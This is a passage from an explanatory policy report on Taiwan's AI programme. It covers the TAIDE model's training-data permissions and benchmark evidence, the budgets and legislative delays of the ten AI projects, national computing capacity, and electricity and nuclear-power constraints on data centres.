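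Authors, publishers and broadcasters often own the better training material. In 2023 Taiwan's intellectual property office advised that training a model involves copying, so developers need permission unless an exception such as fair use applies. It also said that only a court can decide whether an exception applies. TAIDE's developers therefore asked for permission for each work. Chang Chau-lyan, the head of the national supercomputing centre, takes a more permissive view and says that developers around the world are relying on fair use (Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026)).

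One solution would be a statutory licence, which the law professor Chang Chung-hsin suggested to the intellectual property office. Developers could use a work without permission but would have to pay for it. In September 2026 MODA asked authors and publishers to donate texts, with the right to withdraw them later, and Lin gave two of his own books. A month later the ministry proposed that AI companies should pay for the data they use, but it has not settled the rates, how to divide the money or when payments would start. The intellectual property office's guidelines on generative AI were also still a draft in October. Until these questions are settled, a publisher that expects AI companies to pay has good reason to withhold its best texts.

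Hou now says that MODA will work with both foreign and Taiwanese developers so that more models learn from the corpus. This may do more for Taiwanese culture than TAIDE can, because most people will probably keep using commercial models. It would also weaken the case for TAIDE, since foreign models trained on the same text would be at less of a disadvantage.

### Whether leading models still do worse

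The main evidence that TAIDE handles Taiwanese material better than foreign models is a comparison the NSTC presented to the Control Yuan in November 2024. On the five tasks, an 8-billion-parameter TAIDE model did almost as well as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and scored far higher for accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The investigators concluded that TAIDE was about level with the mainstream models of the time and clearly better on Taiwanese culture and usage.

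The result suggests that extra training on local text can greatly improve a small model. It does not show that TAIDE was better than the leading commercial models, because the NSTC compared it only with open ones. The NSTC also funds TAIDE, and the developers had built it for the tasks in the comparison. New versions of TAIDE and its rivals have come out in the two years since, so the scores are little help in choosing a model today.

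The NSTC's estimate of training data cannot fill this gap, because a small share of a huge collection can still be a lot of text. If a company trained a model on ten trillion tokens and 0.1% were in Traditional Chinese, that would be ten billion tokens, more than MODA's entire corpus. The real share may be much lower. Models can also apply what they learn in one language or script to another, and many now search the web for facts missing from their training data. Searching helps less with tone, vocabulary and the political assumptions behind an answer, which are what worried people about the Academia Sinica model.

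It is therefore unclear whether today's leading models still do worse on Taiwanese language and culture. MODA's December 2026 account of the corpus describes companies that train models on it but includes no test scores. Better evidence may come from Twinkle AI, a Taiwanese developer community that uses the corpus to train small models. Its founder was due to present an open set of Taiwanese test questions at the DIGITIMES event in November. A useful test would put the same questions to TAIDE and the unmodified Gemma model, to show how much the Taiwanese text adds, and to the leading commercial models, to show whether people in Taiwan have a reason to use TAIDE.

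## Whether money, computing power and electricity match the targets

The government plans to spend about NT$190 billion (roughly US$6 billion) on the ten AI projects over several years. NDC head Yeh Chun-hsien gave this total in April 2026, 鉅亨網 reported. That is about 1.3% of the NT$15 trillion in output that Lai promises by 2040, so the projects depend on companies investing far more than the state does. The projects also need enough computing power and electricity for the firms and researchers meant to use AI.

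### How much the government plans to spend

Officials have given several totals for the programme, so its size can appear to keep changing. When Lai opened a computing centre in Tainan in December 2025, he said the government would invest 上千億元 (NT$100 billion or more) by 2040, according to the 鉅亨網 reporter 黃. That could include NT$190 billion. 台灣大紀元's *AI新十大建設4年投入逾1300億 卓榮泰：人才培育是靈魂* reports that in November 2026 Cho announced an initial sum of more than NT$130 billion over the next four years.

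These figures are compatible. If Cho meant 2027 to 2030, adding the NT$31.1 billion planned for 2026 gives about NT$161 billion. That leaves a little under NT$30 billion for later years, or for programmes not included in Cho's initial sum.

The cabinet has proposed NT$40.6 billion for 2027, nearly a third more than in 2026 and about 1% of the proposed central government budget. Lai announced the figure in August (陳, 2026, *賴清德拍板明年普發1萬元 總預算3.9兆「AI紅利全民共享」*). Spending that much in 2027 would leave an average of about NT$30 billion a year from Cho's total for 2028 to 2030. Unless the government adds money later, spending will peak in 2027, just before the first targets fall due.

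Several other sums are easy to confuse with these, partly because three of them are close to NT$100 billion.

| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NT$31.1 billion | 2026 | The ten AI projects |
| NT$40.6 billion | 2027, proposed | The ten AI projects |
| Over NT$130 billion | "Next four years" | Initial spending on the ten AI projects |
| About NT$190 billion | Several years | The ten AI projects in total |
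| NT$100 billion | Eight years | Help for small firms and traditional industries |
| Over NT$100 billion | No period given | Cho's goal for venture capital |
| NT$89.7 billion | 2027, proposed | The NSTC's own budget |
| NT$182.3 billion | 2027, proposed | The government's technology budget |

In August Lai said the government would change the law and provide the NT$100 billion for small firms through easier access to finance, larger tax credits for investment and help using AI computing power. A loan or tax credit is worth less to a firm than a grant of the same size, and a tax credit does little for an unprofitable firm.

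The technology budget pays for much more than AI, although its biggest increase is for sovereign AI computing, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan unveils four semiconductor pillars for Smart Nation 2.0 plan*. In July, the NSTC put the budget at NT$176.8 billion, 中央社 reported. Lai later gave NT$229.2 billion for "science and technology development plans", including the NT$40.6 billion for the ten projects. Lai was probably using a wider definition, because the growth rates given with the two figures also imply different totals for 2026, about NT$203 billion for Lai's and NT$167 billion for the NSTC's.

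### The dispute in the legislature

The cabinet sent the 2026 budget to the legislature at the end of August 2025. The Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party objected that it left out a pay rise for the armed forces and better pensions for retired police and firefighters. The budget stalled after the Taiwan People's Party asked the legislature in October to reconsider sending it to committee, ETtoday reported. The parties were also divided over a new law that gave local governments a larger share of tax revenue. Partly because of this law, the central government expected to collect NT$302.5 billion less than the year before (陳, 2026, *總預算卡350天創憲政紀錄 立院明日恐爆表決大戰*).

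The budget reached the committees only on 21 April 2026, after the speaker, Han Kuo-yu, had brought the parties together. They agreed that ministries could start spending on new programmes during the review, and that legislators would not cut this money. Nine days later, Yeh said the legislature had yet to review about NT$11 billion of the year's NT$31.1 billion for the AI projects. Under the agreement, ministries did not have to wait for that review before spending. The delay probably did most of its harm in the months before the agreement, when ministries could not count on money for anything new.

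By 11 June the committees had not reviewed the budgets of the NSTC, MODA or the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which run much of the AI programme. Lai said Taiwan's development could not wait and warned that legislators would soon have two annual budgets before them at once. The Kuomintang said it would look for waste more strictly and precisely than the year before, citing unnecessary operating costs and publicity contracts that only certain media companies could win. Lo Ting-wei, a convener of the education and culture committee, denied that legislators were refusing to review the budget and said they were following procedure.

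The legislature passed the 2026 budget on 14 August 2026, nearly a year after receiving it. The budget totalled NT$2.99 trillion, including NT$63.4 billion for drones, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). The drone money was about twice the year's budget for the ten AI projects.

Legislators cut NT$48 billion, or about 1.6%, from the cabinet's proposed budget. The year before, they had cut NT$207.5 billion (杜, *快訊／耗時351天 115年度中央政府總預算三讀「砍1.689%」*, 2026). The Kuomintang's caucus leader, Fu Kun-chi, called the smaller cut a gesture of "great goodwill", while the cabinet called the cuts "irrational" (Focus Taiwan, *KMT, Cabinet trade barbs over cuts to central government budget*, 2026).

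The cabinet's complaints about the 2026 budget suggest that the legislature left funding for the AI projects largely intact. The cabinet spokeswoman's seven objections, listed in *立法院通過115年度總預算 行政院：歷經351天七大非理性作為* (邱 and 許, 2026), covered the communications regulator, government publicity, the president's and premier's expenses, and human rights work, among other things, but not AI. Smaller cuts may still have affected individual ministries' AI work.

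The delay probably did more harm. By the end of August the government had carried out only 51% of its planned spending on public construction for 2026. The NDC expected a rush in the fourth quarter to bring the figure above 95%. These figures include roads, railways and other non-AI work, so they are only a rough guide to progress on the ten projects.

Relations had improved somewhat by November, when the legislature passed the NT$607.6 billion supplementary budget. Cho thanked all parties for discussing it rationally, according to 三立新聞網's *6076億追加預算通過！行政院讚聲：行政與立法良性互動的展現*. In August, Lai had put the NT$235.7 billion for the planned cash payment in the 2027 budget, so the payment may still depend on a later vote.

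The 2027 budget has moved faster than the 2026 budget, which did not reach committee until April. It passed its first reading on 2 October, as 張 (2026) reported in *2預算案及普發2萬特別條例 立院皆一讀付委審查*, and was in committee by the end of the month. However, the legislature does not appear to have passed it by early December, and the NT$40.6 billion for AI still needs its approval. The Kuomintang promises strict scrutiny of the budget, but it has also proposed a cash payment of NT$20,000 per person, twice the cabinet's figure.

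### Computing power

Taiwan's supercomputers had a combined capacity of 103.5 petaflops (PF) in November 2024, the 11th highest in the world, according to figures the NSTC gave the Control Yuan. One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. South Korea was one place ahead with 213.1 PF, while Japan had 940.7 PF and the United States 6,475.6 PF. Per person, Taiwan had slightly more capacity than South Korea but less than Japan and Singapore.

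The ranking is an imperfect measure of AI capacity. It counts only machines whose owners submit results to an international list of supercomputers, and many companies do not submit their data centres. It also measures performance on the high-precision calculations that scientists use in simulations, whereas AI chips mostly work at lower precision.

The NSTC aims to reach 480 PF by 2029, more than four times the 2024 level. The chip programme is meant to provide 280 PF by 2028 with machines that replace the national supercomputers Taiwania 2 and Taiwania 3. A programme for southern Taiwan would add 200 PF by 2029. The NSTC expects this to raise Taiwan's rank considerably, but that depends on how much other countries build in the meantime.

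The government's main new site is the cloud computing centre in Tainan that Lai opened on 12 December 2025. It houses 晶創26, then the fastest AI supercomputer in Taiwan. The centre connects to a landing station for undersea cables and to the island's fibre network, so it also serves as a backup for communications. Chunghwa Telecom and Japan's NTT are working with the national supercomputing centre on an all-optical network, which Lai said would send data faster and use much less energy. Lai wants small companies and start-ups to get computing power as easily as water or electricity.

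A second data centre is planned for Shalun, also in Tainan. 黃 reported that the NSTC expects the electricity supply for its main AI computing facilities to grow from 5.1 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2025 to 23 MW in 2029.

Even 480 PF may fall well short of demand. Yang Jui-lin, a research director at the Industrial Technology Research Institute, said in 2024 that manufacturers, universities and hospitals needed more computing power than they could get. The Control Yuan doubted that the state could meet this demand alone if AI spread to every industry. It recommended working with private companies and studying methods, such as those published by DeepSeek, for reducing the computing power that models need. Yuh-Jye Lee of Academia Sinica suggested that the government spend only half its computing budget on equipment and the rest on cloud services, because hardware goes out of date quickly.

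The government already relied on private help in 2024, when about a fifth of Taiwan's listed capacity came from Taipei-1, a 22.3 PF supercomputer on which the economics ministry works with Nvidia. In April 2026 MODA started a scheme under which private companies build, own and operate computing centres and receive tax incentives. Chuang (2026) explained in *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects* that the government has little money to build such centres itself and would struggle to run them at a profit.

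MODA minister Lin Yi-jing said on 1 September that within a year the scheme should add the equivalent of more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations (Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026)). A modern AI GPU needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 10,000 would use 15 to 20 MW. Private companies would therefore build almost as much capacity in one year as the NSTC plans to have by 2029.

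MODA's goal is still modest beside South Korea's plan to buy 260,000 GPUs. South Korea has just over twice Taiwan's population, and its planned purchase is about twelve times as large per person. The comparison is rough, because the Korean figure is a total and MODA's covers one year of one scheme. Taiwan does not need to match South Korea if its companies mainly adapt and use existing models, but training large models of its own would be much harder with this much computing power.

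The government also has less say over who can use privately owned machines and at what price. A centre that earns more by renting its GPUs to a large foreign customer has little reason to reserve them for a small factory in Changhua. MODA could make access for small firms a condition of the tax incentives.

### Electricity

In July 2024 the Ministry of Economic Affairs forecast that AI's electricity demand would rise more than ninefold, from 0.24 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 2.28 GW by 2028. The NSTC's planned 23 MW is about 1% of the 2028 figure, so the risk to the power supply comes almost entirely from commercial data centres. The ministry expected Taiwan's total electricity demand to grow by about 2.8% a year over the decade to 2033.

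Officials say this forecast is generous. An official from the ministry's Energy Administration told the Control Yuan's investigators that 2 GW was about the output of two large gas-fired units. The ministry had made one estimate from companies' applications for power and another from expected server sales, then used the higher one. But the official admitted it was hard to predict how widely companies would use AI. The forecast also came before the ten projects, which aim to speed up that use.

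The investigators suspected that the ministry had set the figure too low, and compared it with two foreign forecasts. The ministry expected demand in Taiwan to grow from 0.24 to 2.28 GW in five years, or about 57% a year. A study for the US Department of Energy expected electricity use by American data centres to grow by 13% to 27% a year from 2023 to 2028, which is slower, though the investigators called it clearly faster. Their case is better supported by the International Energy Agency's forecast that the AI industry's demand worldwide would grow at least tenfold in three years, from 2023 to 2026.

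Location may be a more immediate problem than the total amount of electricity. Northern Taiwan uses more electricity than it generates and brings in the rest from farther south. In August 2024 Tseng Wen-sheng, chairman of the state power company Taipower, said the company would not approve power for large AI data centres north of Taoyuan, to relieve pressure on transmission lines. The ministry told the investigators that it did not want data centres that employ few people but use a lot of power to widen the north's shortage.

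The restriction makes sense for the grid, but some companies want their data centres close to their customers. New transmission lines take time to build, and the energy official said companies would have to decide whether the wait was worth it. The Control Yuan warned that some might not invest at all and asked the ministry to review the structure of the grid. The government's choice of Tainan avoids the problem because models can usually be trained far from their users. The south suits training better than it suits services that must respond almost instantly.

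Business groups continue to press the government on energy, which the European Chamber included in its November 2026 recommendations. Much of the political argument is about nuclear power. Taiwan closed its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant on the southern coast, in May 2025 under the ruling party's "nuclear-free homeland" policy. In a referendum that August, most voters supported restarting the plant, but the yes votes fell short of the legal threshold. A year later, on the day it passed the 2026 budget, the legislature approved another referendum, on abolishing the nuclear-free policy, according to 愛傳媒's *歷經266天 立院三讀通過總預算 韓國瑜喊話政院依法副署、執行* (2026).

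Supporters of nuclear power want a steady, low-carbon source that does not rely on frequent shipments of gas, which China could block. Opponents point to the danger of earthquakes and the lack of a permanent site for the waste. Maanshan's two reactors could produce about 1.9 GW, close to the extra demand the ministry expects from AI. But even after a vote to abolish the policy, a reactor would need safety inspections and possibly new fuel before it could restart, which may take too long to help with the 2028 targets. Maanshan is also in the south, while the shortage is in the north, so restarting it would do little for companies that want to build data centres in Taipei unless Taipower also strengthens the lines between the two regions.
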